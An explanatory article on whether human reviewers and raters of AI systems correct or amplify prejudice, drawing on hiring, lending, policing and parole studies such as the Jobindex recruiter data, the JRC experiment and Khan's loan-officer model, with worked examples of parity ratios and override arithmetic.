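# When AI systems amplify the prejudices of the humans overseeing them

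## What does it mean for an AI system to amplify an overseer's prejudice?

Human oversight of AI means having people supervise an AI system to catch its errors and unfair decisions. Overseers have prejudices too, so their supervision can make outcomes fairer or less fair. An AI system amplifies an overseer's prejudice when the two together produce an outcome more biased in the direction of that prejudice than the overseer would have produced alone.

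When a recruiter at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, opens a vacancy, a matching model shows the recruiter 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can contact some of them, pass over others, search the database by hand, or ignore the list. If the model ranks women too low, the recruiter can correct for it, but a recruiter who prefers men can use the same freedom to put women at a further disadvantage.

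An overseer is anyone whose judgement helps check or shape an AI system, as either a reviewer or a rater. A reviewer, like the recruiter, sees a model's recommendation on a case and makes or approves the final decision. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. A rater works earlier, labelling data or comparing a model's outputs, and developers then train the model on those judgements. For chatbots, they mostly do this by training a reward model to predict what people would prefer, then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the chatbot to score well on that prediction. Designers say there is a human in the loop when a person takes part in each decision or each training judgement.

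The two jobs overlap because decisions that people and AI make together become training data for the next system, a cycle that *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes. Jobindex trained its model on candidates' replies to recruiters' messages, so only people whom a recruiter had chosen to contact could influence it. The model under-recommends women, and Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, suspect that it learned this from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs in the search results.

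In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list judging justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, along with spotting failures and stepping in. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly for such reasons. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn that oversight can itself introduce bias. Participants in a workshop run by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, raised a similar worry after working through two real cases from health and welfare. They noticed that the reviewers were supposed to check systems that developers had built on the reviewers' own biased intuitions (AlgoSoc, *Interactive workshop*, 2025). Reviewers will find little that looks wrong in output that reflects their own biases.

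### What counts as the overseer's prejudice

Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, write the reviewer's task as a function:

ρ(x, y, z) → accept or reject

Here x is the case, y is the model's output and z is the reviewer's expertise. In the paper's example, a moderator reads a forum message, sees that the model classified it as hate speech, and agrees or disagrees.

Prejudice here means that a decision shifts systematically with a person's group when everything relevant to the decision stays the same. Across many pairs of one man and one woman with equal experience and equal rank on the list, a recruiter prejudiced against women keeps the man more often. A tired recruiter who drops good candidates haphazardly makes many mistakes, but over enough cases they affect men and women equally. This random error lowers accuracy without favouring either group.

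The model's own bias is already in y before the recruiter does anything. An institution's rules are another source of unequal outcomes. A rule that rejects everyone with a two-year career break will probably affect mothers most, even if the recruiter applying it has no prejudice. Workload rules can matter too. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers consider this a plausible reason for the monthly swings in gender balance.

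Prejudice can be hidden, or even unconscious. Jobindex now hides names, photographs and gender from the search results, so any bias there has to be based on clues such as education or past job titles.

### How reviewers take advice

Research on how people use machine advice describes three tendencies, and each has a different effect on bias.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available signs that it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system did not alert them, and errors of commission, where they act on bad guidance. A reviewer with automation bias fails to correct the model's bias.

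Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. In hiring, an averse reviewer decides much as they would have without a model, so any prejudice they have still affects the decision.

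*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats these two as opposites, too much compliance and too little, but the same people can show either. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that links the difference to the task. It found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise tend to avoid it.

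Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and rejecting it when it does not. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers behaved somewhat like this with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Professional intuition is not the same as a stereotype, and an officer is right to resist a faulty recommendation. But the same habit limits how much a fair model can correct a prejudiced officer, because its advice has the least influence when it contradicts the officer's prejudice.

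### Measuring the gap

The basic quantity is the group gap, the difference in outcomes between two groups of comparable people, such as equally qualified men and women. Researchers often give it as a difference in percentage points. Another common form is the demographic parity ratio:

ratio = share of women selected ÷ share of men selected

A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio below 1 means that women are selected less often. The ratio and the gap can give quite different impressions. The ratio is 0.8 both when 40% of women and 50% of men are selected and when 4% of women and 5% of men are, but the gap is ten percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

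A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This 80% rule comes from US hiring guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines' framework inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Researchers still use 0.8 as a convenient threshold.

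*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) points out a known weakness of parity. If one group contains more qualified people, an employer can still reach a perfect ratio by picking unqualified members of the other. This is why parity should be measured among comparable people. An alternative measure, equality of opportunity, requires only that qualified people in both groups have the same chance of selection.

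Whatever the measure, finding out how oversight affects bias requires comparing the gap for the human alone, the model alone, and the two together. Suppose recruiters working alone shortlist 30% of men and 20% of comparable women, a gap of ten points, and the model alone would produce a gap of four points.

| Gap with recruiter and model together | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Correction: the recruiter has reduced the model's bias |
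| 7 points | The recruiter has made the model's list less fair, though the result is fairer than the recruiter alone |
| 10 points | Pass-through: the recruiter's bias arrives at full strength, as if there were no AI |
| 14 points | Amplification: the result is more biased than the recruiter alone |

The evidence is harder to interpret when the model is more biased than the recruiter. If the recruiter's gap is four points, the model's is ten and the joint gap is seven, the recruiter has corrected part of the model's bias, but the outcome is still worse than the recruiter would have produced alone. This meets the bare definition of amplification, but the model's own bias may explain the entire increase. The evidence is much clearer when the joint gap exceeds both of the others, or when the experimenters know that the model's advice was fair.

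Kaya and Bogers report parity ratios for recruiters alone, the model alone and the two together at Jobindex, using 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. When recruiters skipped the model's list and searched by hand, the candidates they contacted had a parity ratio of 0.813. If Jobindex had contacted the top names on each list, the ratio would have been 0.699. When recruiters consulted the list first, the ratio was 0.854. The two together did better than either alone, which makes this a case of correction. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the searches recruiters made after consulting the list. The candidates they took from the list had a ratio of 0.791, while those they then found by hand had a ratio of 0.876.

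Two things weaken the comparison. First, the main figures compare contacted candidates with every available CV, not with equally qualified people, so part of the gap may reflect who suits which vacancy. Suitability is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since men were over-represented in 85% of job categories even when candidates were compared within a category. Second, recruiters chose when to consult the model. Its lists were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where they did so (0.710, against 0.699 overall), so the two sets of vacancies differed before any recruiter intervened.

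### Why the human-alone figure matters

Many studies lack a human-alone condition, so they can't show whether AI advice amplified prejudice or reduced it. Reviewers who show a ten-point gap with AI advice might have shown a gap of five points without it, or fifteen. Researchers can measure this baseline by randomly giving some reviewers no advice, or by recording each person's judgement before and after the advice. Kahn and colleagues used the second method when they had 236 West Point cadets identify a military target, hear from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. This method needs fewer participants, but it makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, while most reviewers at work see the recommendation straight away.

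A study may also show that a biased model sways reviewers who had no prior prejudice. This is a real harm, but it differs from amplifying a reviewer's prejudice because the prejudice comes from the model, and repairing the model would remove it. That repair would not stop a reviewer from unfairly overriding fair advice. Some researchers prefer one term for all these interactions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "compound human-AI bias" rather than "bias amplification" because human and machine biases can combine in ways other than strengthening each other. The broader term is useful for surveying the field, but it leaves out the comparison with the human alone, which is what matters here.

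Even when a study includes a human-alone condition, a careless choice of measure can mislead. Daish and colleagues asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. They balanced both the candidates' criminal histories and the AI's advice across race and sex. The average participant's denial rates for black and white candidates differed by 27 percentage points when working alone, 19 with the AI's advice, and 14 with the advice and a chart about the model's supposed bias. By this measure, AI advice appears to reduce prejudice.

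However, Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap but not its direction, so that opposite leanings would not cancel out. Random error therefore counts as bias, especially when people make few decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, split evenly by race. Somebody who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32, almost exactly the published figures. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant. Still, the match is so close that the falling gap is weak evidence of any change in prejudice. The match doesn't show that participants were unbiased either, since some of them may have leaned heavily one way.

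A second test takes into account the direction of each reviewer's prejudice. Researchers ask reviewers beforehand which group they prefer and how strongly, then check whether their decisions follow those preferences more closely with AI than without. If half of a firm's recruiters favour men and half favour women, and a new tool makes every one of them more lopsided, the firm's overall gap stays at zero. But each recruiter's preference now has a larger effect on their decisions, and that increase is amplification. The test misses prejudices that people won't admit to or don't know they have.

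To tell whether a model has amplified its raters' prejudice, we compare the bias in their ratings with the trained model's behaviour. Suppose raters choose between pairs of short stories that differ only in whether the engineer is a man or a woman, and they pick the story with the man 60% of the time. If the trained model then writes male engineers in about 60% of its stories, it has reproduced the raters' bias, but if it does so in 90%, training has amplified that bias. We also need to check how the model behaved before it learned from the ratings, because a model that already wrote male engineers 90% of the time did not get that tendency from the raters.

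## How can a biased reviewer make a fair model's decisions unfair?

A reviewer can make a fair model's decisions unfair by overriding them more often for one group than for another. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B, and a fair model recommends 40 from each. A reviewer prejudiced against group B rejects 5% of the recommended applicants in group A and approves 10% of the others. In group B, the reviewer rejects 25% of the recommended applicants and approves only 5% of the others.

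| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewer rejects | 2 | 10 |
| Reviewer rescues | 6 | 3 |
| Final selection | 44 | 33 |

The final selection has a gap of 11 percentage points and a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 warning threshold. Yet the reviewer agreed with the model on 179 of the 200 applicants, or almost 90%. A manager who monitored only this agreement rate would probably see nothing wrong.

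Because the model recommends the same share of each group, a simple formula gives the gap:

gap = share recommended × difference in rejection rates + share not recommended × difference in rescue rates

Here the gap is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11, with rejections accounting for eight percentage points and rescues for three. Rescues contribute a larger share when places are scarce. If the model recommended only five people from each group, the same override rates would produce a gap of just under six points, nearly five of them from rescues. Most of the bias would then come from exceptions made for people in group A, which can easily be mistaken for generosity.

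Whether this is amplification depends on what the reviewer would have done without the model. If the reviewer alone would have chosen 44 people from group A and 38 from group B, the gap would have been six points, and the fair model has amplified it to 11. If the reviewer alone would have chosen 44 and 29, the gap would have been 15 points, and the same model has reduced it to 11.

### How a group can do worse than under either alone

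In the case of amplification, Group B gets 33 places, although the model alone would have given it 40 and the reviewer alone 38. This can happen because the model and the reviewer would choose different people.

Suppose the model and the reviewer would both choose the same 28 applicants from group B. The model also recommends 12 people the reviewer would not have chosen, and passes over 10 the reviewer would have chosen. The reviewer rejects 10 of the model's 12, but gives up 7 of their own 10 because the model did not recommend them. The reviewer therefore selects 28 + 2 + 3 = 33 people from group B. In group A, the reviewer ignores the model whenever they disagree, and selects the same 44 people as before. The reviewer has used the model's advice mainly as a reason to turn down people from group B, which is called selective adherence.

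Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which models avoid this problem. They assume that for each type of applicant, such as people with the same education and credit history, a reviewer either adopts the model's recommendation or decides as they would have alone. They call a model "compliance-robustly fair" if no pattern of following and ignoring it can produce a larger gap between groups than the reviewer would alone. Such a model must have a gap no larger than the reviewer's. For every type of applicant, it must also be at least as generous as the reviewer to the disfavoured group and no more generous to the favoured group.

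The model in the example has no gap of its own, but it is not immune, because it passes over 10 people in group B whom the reviewer would have chosen. The group totals appear to meet the theorem's requirement, since the model chooses more people from group B than the reviewer does (40 versus 38) and fewer from group A (40 versus 44). The failure shows up only when we compare the model's choices with the reviewer's type by type.

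Ge and colleagues show that it may be impossible to build a model that is immune to the reviewer's overrides, fair on its own and more accurate than the reviewer. If the reviewer has no bias, the only immune model is one that copies the reviewer exactly. But immunity has to hold for every possible pattern of overrides, including many that no real reviewer would follow, so a model that isn't immune may still do no harm in practice.

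In practice, human overrides can make decisions less fair or more fair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. A few lenders beat the model on both accuracy and equity, but there is no established way to identify them in advance. In child welfare, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose judgement narrowed a racial gap from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

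### Experiments on selective adherence

Two sets of Dutch experiments tested whether people in public administration take advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first study were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

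The second study, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study could not test it, and the effect may also be weak or absent among people who make such decisions for a living.

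The positive result also lacks a human-alone baseline, so it could be pass-through rather than amplification.

In the police experiment in *‘Just like I thought’*, 124 officers each responded to up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), giving 294 responses in total. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. Earlier interviews had established which place most officers would favour. For the robbery, they favoured the place near the motorway because, they said, such robbers nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the favoured place and whether it gave a reason.

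Officers' trust in the advice averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale when it matched their intuition. When it did not, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Only the effect of matching was statistically significant, though a larger study might detect a small benefit from explanations. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, but this result only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

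The differences in trust are fairly small, and officers rated even counter-intuitive advice above the middle of the scale. The researchers also excluded from their analysis a group that had received no recommendation, because they could not use it to test their hypotheses. An officer who followed a recommendation to wait by the motorway might therefore have gone there anyway.

Together, the experiments moderately support the idea that people prefer advice that fits what they already think. The evidence that this applies to ethnic prejudice comes mainly from one study, and the attempt to replicate it with civil servants failed.

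### How a more accurate prediction can widen the gap

A reviewer can also amplify prejudice without changing how they treat advice at all. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, a working paper in economics, shows how this could happen when a lender replaces a crude prediction tool with a better one. A loan officer sees a prediction of each applicant's risk of default and adds a penalty if the applicant belongs to a minority:

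score = true risk + noise + μ (for minority applicants only)

The officer denies the loan if the score is above a cutoff, λ. True risk has the same distribution in both groups. The noise is the prediction's error, which averages zero for everyone, so the prediction is unbiased. The error's typical size is its standard deviation, σ. A better model reduces σ and changes nothing else.

Let λ be 0.5 and μ be 0.1. The officer then denies white applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.5, but minority applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.4. For two applicants with the same true risk, the gap in their chances of denial is

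gap = Φ((λ − true risk) ÷ σ) − Φ((λ − μ − true risk) ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives the results for two levels of true risk, with a noisy model (σ = 0.2) and a precise one (σ = 0.05).

| True risk | Noise (σ) | White applicants denied | Minority applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
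| 0.45 | 0.05 | 16% | 84% | 68 points |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | under 0.1% | 2% | 2 points |

An applicant with a true risk of 0.45 is between the two cutoffs, so with a perfect prediction the officer would always approve them if they were white and always deny them if they were not. With the noisy model, 40% of minority applicants at this level get a loan because the prediction happens to put them below 0.4. Khan describes them as "saved by randomness". The precise model removes most of these lucky errors, while also protecting white applicants from unlucky ones.

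At a true risk of 0.30, an applicant is far enough below both cutoffs that only a large error can lead to a denial. Such errors lead to more denials for minority applicants because their cutoff is closer. The precise model makes large errors rare, so almost everyone at this risk gets a loan and the gap nearly disappears. At a true risk of 0.60, the gap also falls from 15 points to 2, because the officer now denies almost everyone.

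Greater precision therefore concentrates discrimination on the people between the cutoffs and reduces it for those far from them. These two effects would almost exactly cancel if applicants were spread evenly across all levels of risk, but the total changes when applicants cluster. If their risks follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.17, one of three distributions that Khan examines, many applicants are close to the cutoffs, and switching from the noisy model to the precise one raises the overall gap from about 15 points to 22. If a stricter lender sets λ at 0.25, few applicants are close to the cutoffs, and the overall gap falls from about 8 points to 5.

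Even for the stricter lender, whether the disparity shrinks or grows depends on the measure. With the noisy model, the lender approves about 17% of white applicants and 9% of minority applicants. With the precise model, it approves about 7.5% and 2%. The gap in percentage points narrows, but the ratio of minority to white approval rates falls from 0.53 to 0.29.

Khan finds that the total changes most when the old tool's predictions were very noisy and the officer's penalty is large. If the old tool was already accurate or the prejudice is mild, the changes nearly cancel. He compares two prediction tools, so his result shows amplification in the strict sense only if the officer's unaided estimates would have been about as noisy as the old tool's.

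Khan's mechanism could explain why a lender's racial gap grew after it adopted AI, even if neither the AI model nor its training data is biased. Investigators would naturally suspect the model or the data first, but if this mechanism is responsible, they would find no bias there to remove. Khan suggests limiting the officer's discretion instead.

### Would the penalty stay the same?

The result depends on the officer still adding 0.1 to minority applicants' scores after the predictions improve. Khan defends this as a short-run assumption. Officers often do not know what goes into a prediction or how accurate it is, and a lender may upgrade its model without telling them. Officers also make many decisions quickly and get little feedback. He accepts that the penalty may change over a longer period.

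The officer would not have to eliminate the penalty to solve the problem. Cutting it from 0.1 to roughly 0.03 would keep the gap at about 20 points for the applicant with a true risk of 0.45. Cutting it to about 0.07 would be enough to keep the overall gap at 15 points in the clustered population.

Whether officers would make such a cut depends on why they penalise minority applicants. If they dislike lending to them, a more accurate prediction gives them no reason to stop penalising them. If they wrongly believe that minority applicants are riskier, whether they would make the cut depends on what they think the prediction leaves out.

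An officer might treat the prediction as an unbiased but noisy measure of each person's risk, and use race to compensate for the noise. Better predictions would then reduce discrimination substantially, because race should matter less as the noise falls. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior belief with new evidence, the penalty in a simple version of this case is proportional to the square of the noise. Cutting the noise from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.006, and the gap at a true risk of 0.45 would fall to about three points.

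But an officer might instead think the model misses something about minority applicants because it does not use race. This officer adds the penalty as a correction, and more precision does not remove it. Officers could easily reason this way, since US law often forbids lenders to use race in credit scoring.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analyse a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer believes that men average 70 on a maths test and women average 60, when both really average 65. A model that ignores gender predicts 65 for everyone, which matches the reviewer's overall average and gives the reviewer no reason to change either belief. If the model predicted 75, the reviewer would raise both estimates equally and the ten-point difference would remain. Separate predictions for men and women would correct the mistake, so hiding gender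 from the model can preserve this kind of reviewer's bias.

They also ran an experiment in which people estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, and an average score for similar people. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference between their ratings of the two groups was indistinguishable from zero.

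The results are preliminary, and they are less relevant to prejudice than they first appear because participants did not seem to rate women below men with similar profiles. Their error came mostly from misunderstanding how age and education related to maths scores for each gender. Still, the experiment supports the view that mistaken beliefs about groups can survive advice that contains no information about those groups. Khan's fixed penalty is therefore a reasonable assumption if the reviewer dislikes a group or holds a belief about it that the model's predictions cannot disprove, but a poor one if the reviewer uses group membership only to make up for noisy predictions.

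### Advice as moral cover

The penalty might even grow, because a recruiter who would hesitate to reject a minority candidate on a hunch may feel freer to do so when a screening tool has scored the candidate low. Islam Borinca, interviewed in University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2025), calls this "moral cover". He gives the example of HR managers who accept a tool's rejections of people with "ethnic-sounding" names as objective, although they might question the same pattern in human decisions. His argument is theoretical, with no new data.

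Most of the evidence concerns blame. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) asked people to judge decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. AI input reduced the blame by about as much as advice from another person. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) found that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they are less likely to see a prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

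People who expect less blame have less reason to restrain themselves, so these findings make moral cover plausible. But both studies asked onlookers what they thought of discrimination, and neither measured whether advice made anyone discriminate more.

The closest evidence about behaviour comes from research on dishonesty. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how AI-generated and human-written advice affect honesty. According to VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds*, AI advice corrupted people about as much as human advice did, whether or not they knew its source, while AI advice to be honest had no effect. This fits the idea that people use advice as an excuse to do what they already want to do. However, cheating and prejudice have different motives, and many people who discriminate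 do not think they are doing anything wrong.

Prejudiced reviewers may use a model's recommendation as moral cover for rejecting minority candidates, a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a direct test. Such a test would first measure reviewers' prejudices, then give some of them a recommendation that adds no information to the candidate's file. If the prejudiced reviewers rejected more minority candidates with the recommendation than without it, they would be using it as an excuse.

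Like Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, the studies of blame and dishonesty found little difference between advice from a machine and advice from a person. If moral cover exists, it probably comes from having any adviser to point to. AI could still make it much more common, because few recruiters or loan officers have had a human adviser for every case.

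## What happens when recruiters and lenders review AI recommendations?

In experiments, some recruiters and lenders barely responded to AI advice, some copied its bias almost exactly, and others became fairer with it. Reviewers' own prejudices often still affected the final decisions, but the experiments provide little evidence that the advice made those prejudices stronger.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

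The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran the largest experiment. In the summer of 2023, it had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants for jobs or loans. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, and a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives a shorter account.

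The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In the "job", they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the "loan", they received 100 units of experimental currency, which grew to 300, and they decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals knew the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a short interview questionnaire. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so a prejudiced choice could cost them money.

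About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI, trained without data on gender or nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told reviewers which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so reviewers could see when the generic AI marked a woman down for her gender.

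Reviewers followed the two AIs about equally, and only weakly. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite the warning.

Still, the advice changed which applicants reviewers favoured. Without AI, reviewers tended to favour women, mainly because of the recruiters, as the bankers showed no clear gender preference. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI. The full report finds this reversal among male reviewers and a weaker effect among female reviewers. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not change German reviewers' preference for German applicants.

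To test for amplification, the researchers asked reviewers beforehand which gender and nationality they preferred, and how much each mattered to them. Reviewers who preferred Italians or women chose more of them. But these preferences affected choices about as strongly with either AI as with none, so by this test neither AI amplified the reviewers' prejudices. The evidence is stronger for nationality than for gender, because in one analysis of the group without AI, stated gender preferences did not clearly predict choices.

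### Is biased overriding the same as amplification?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary of the study, adds that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

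The experiment supports the claim that oversight is not enough, because reviewers neither resisted the generic AI's bias nor set aside their own. The claim about overriding does not necessarily mean that reviewers gave less weight to advice they disliked, because the same pattern can appear when they weigh all advice equally.

Suppose a recruiter choosing between a man and a woman picks the man 55% of the time without AI, and any recommendation raises the recommended person's chances by five points. The recruiter then agrees with the AI 60% of the time when it recommends the man and 50% of the time when it recommends the woman. The advice moves the decision by five points in both cases, so the difference in agreement comes entirely from the recruiter's existing preference, even though the recruiter seems to be listening selectively. Selective adherence in the stricter sense would mean that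 the advice moved the decision less when it favoured the woman.

The absence of amplification is also only weakly reassuring, because advice that people hardly use has little chance to amplify their prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted to test Khan's theory that more accurate predictions can help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely. This can happen only if the reviewers' decisions become less noisy, and there is no sign that they did.

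| | Choices without AI | Choices with fair AI | Fair AI's own picks | Choices with generic AI | Generic AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment (per 100 lent) | 109 | 107 | 115 | 110 | 120 |
| Sums completed by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 61 | 60 | 65 |

Reviewers' choices without AI were no better than random, and the AI's advice did not improve them. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that an AI people mostly ignore does not change their prejudices, but much weaker evidence about an AI they rely on.

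The JRC's "fair" AI may also have misjudged some groups, which would have justified some overrides. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose model excluded race and gender. The model still overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Even if the JRC's AI made similar errors, its reviewers would have done better on the whole by following it.

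### Participants who copied the bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased AI advice very closely when screening résumés. The 528 participants, all in the United States, screened candidates for 16 occupations. Half were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student or heritage groups signalled their race.

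Participants first reviewed candidates for one job without AI. They then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. To set the moderate level, the researchers measured how often three language models preferred White candidates, then used those rates or reversed them. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

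Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs, and the resulting gap between the groups.

| AI advice | Favoured White candidates | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 1 point against White candidates |
| Neutral | 49% | 1 point against White candidates |
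| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 25 points for White candidates |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 40 points for White candidates |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 25 points against White candidates |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% | 41 points against White candidates |

The 90% figure makes the outcome sound more extreme than it was, because even participants who followed the severe advice had to give the third place to someone from the other group. In that condition, participants selected about 95% of White candidates and 55% of the others, which is still a large gap, 40 points, between equally qualified people. Severe advice had nearly as much effect for low-status jobs, where participants favoured the recommended group about 85% of the time.

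Participants showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI or received neutral advice, so most of this bias came from the model rather than from the model amplifying their own prejudice.

An even average could hide individual prejudices that cancel out, so Wilson and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test. It measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White people and high status share a key, and faster sorting suggests a stronger mental association. On average, participants associated high status more strongly with White people than with the other groups. But neither their individual scores nor their stated beliefs about each group's competence helped predict their choices. There was no sign that people with stronger stereotypes were more willing to follow advice that matched those stereotypes.

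This analysis was exploratory, and an association between race and status is only one kind of prejudice. Another exploratory result fits poorly with selective adherence. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar kind of bias was easier to notice. People can apparently reject a stereotype they recognise and still follow an equally biased recommendation that doesn't match a familiar stereotype.

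Taking the association test before screening résumés seemed to make participants' choices less stereotyped. For high-status jobs, it raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also combines choices made with and without AI, so the test may have made participants think more about race in general without helping them resist biased advice.

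### Recruiters at work

The Jobindex recruiters had more freedom than the participants in either experiment because they could reject the model's list and search for other candidates. Across 58,765 vacancies, Kaya and Bogers found a women-to-men selection ratio of 0.70 for the model's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters alone and 0.85 for the two together.

These figures support two claims, and the much more secure one is that recruiters corrected some of the model's bias. In the vacancies where they consulted the model, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, while the people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. Both figures come from the same vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement.

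The claim that AI made recruiters fairer is less certain because recruiters chose when to use it. They used it for 37,070 vacancies but not for another 21,695, often depending on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. The published averages imply that the model's top recommendations had a ratio of about 0.71 in the vacancies where recruiters used it and 0.68 in the others. That gap of about 0.03 is close to the final advantage of 0.04 over recruiters working alone, so most of the AI's apparent benefit could come from the choice of vacancies.

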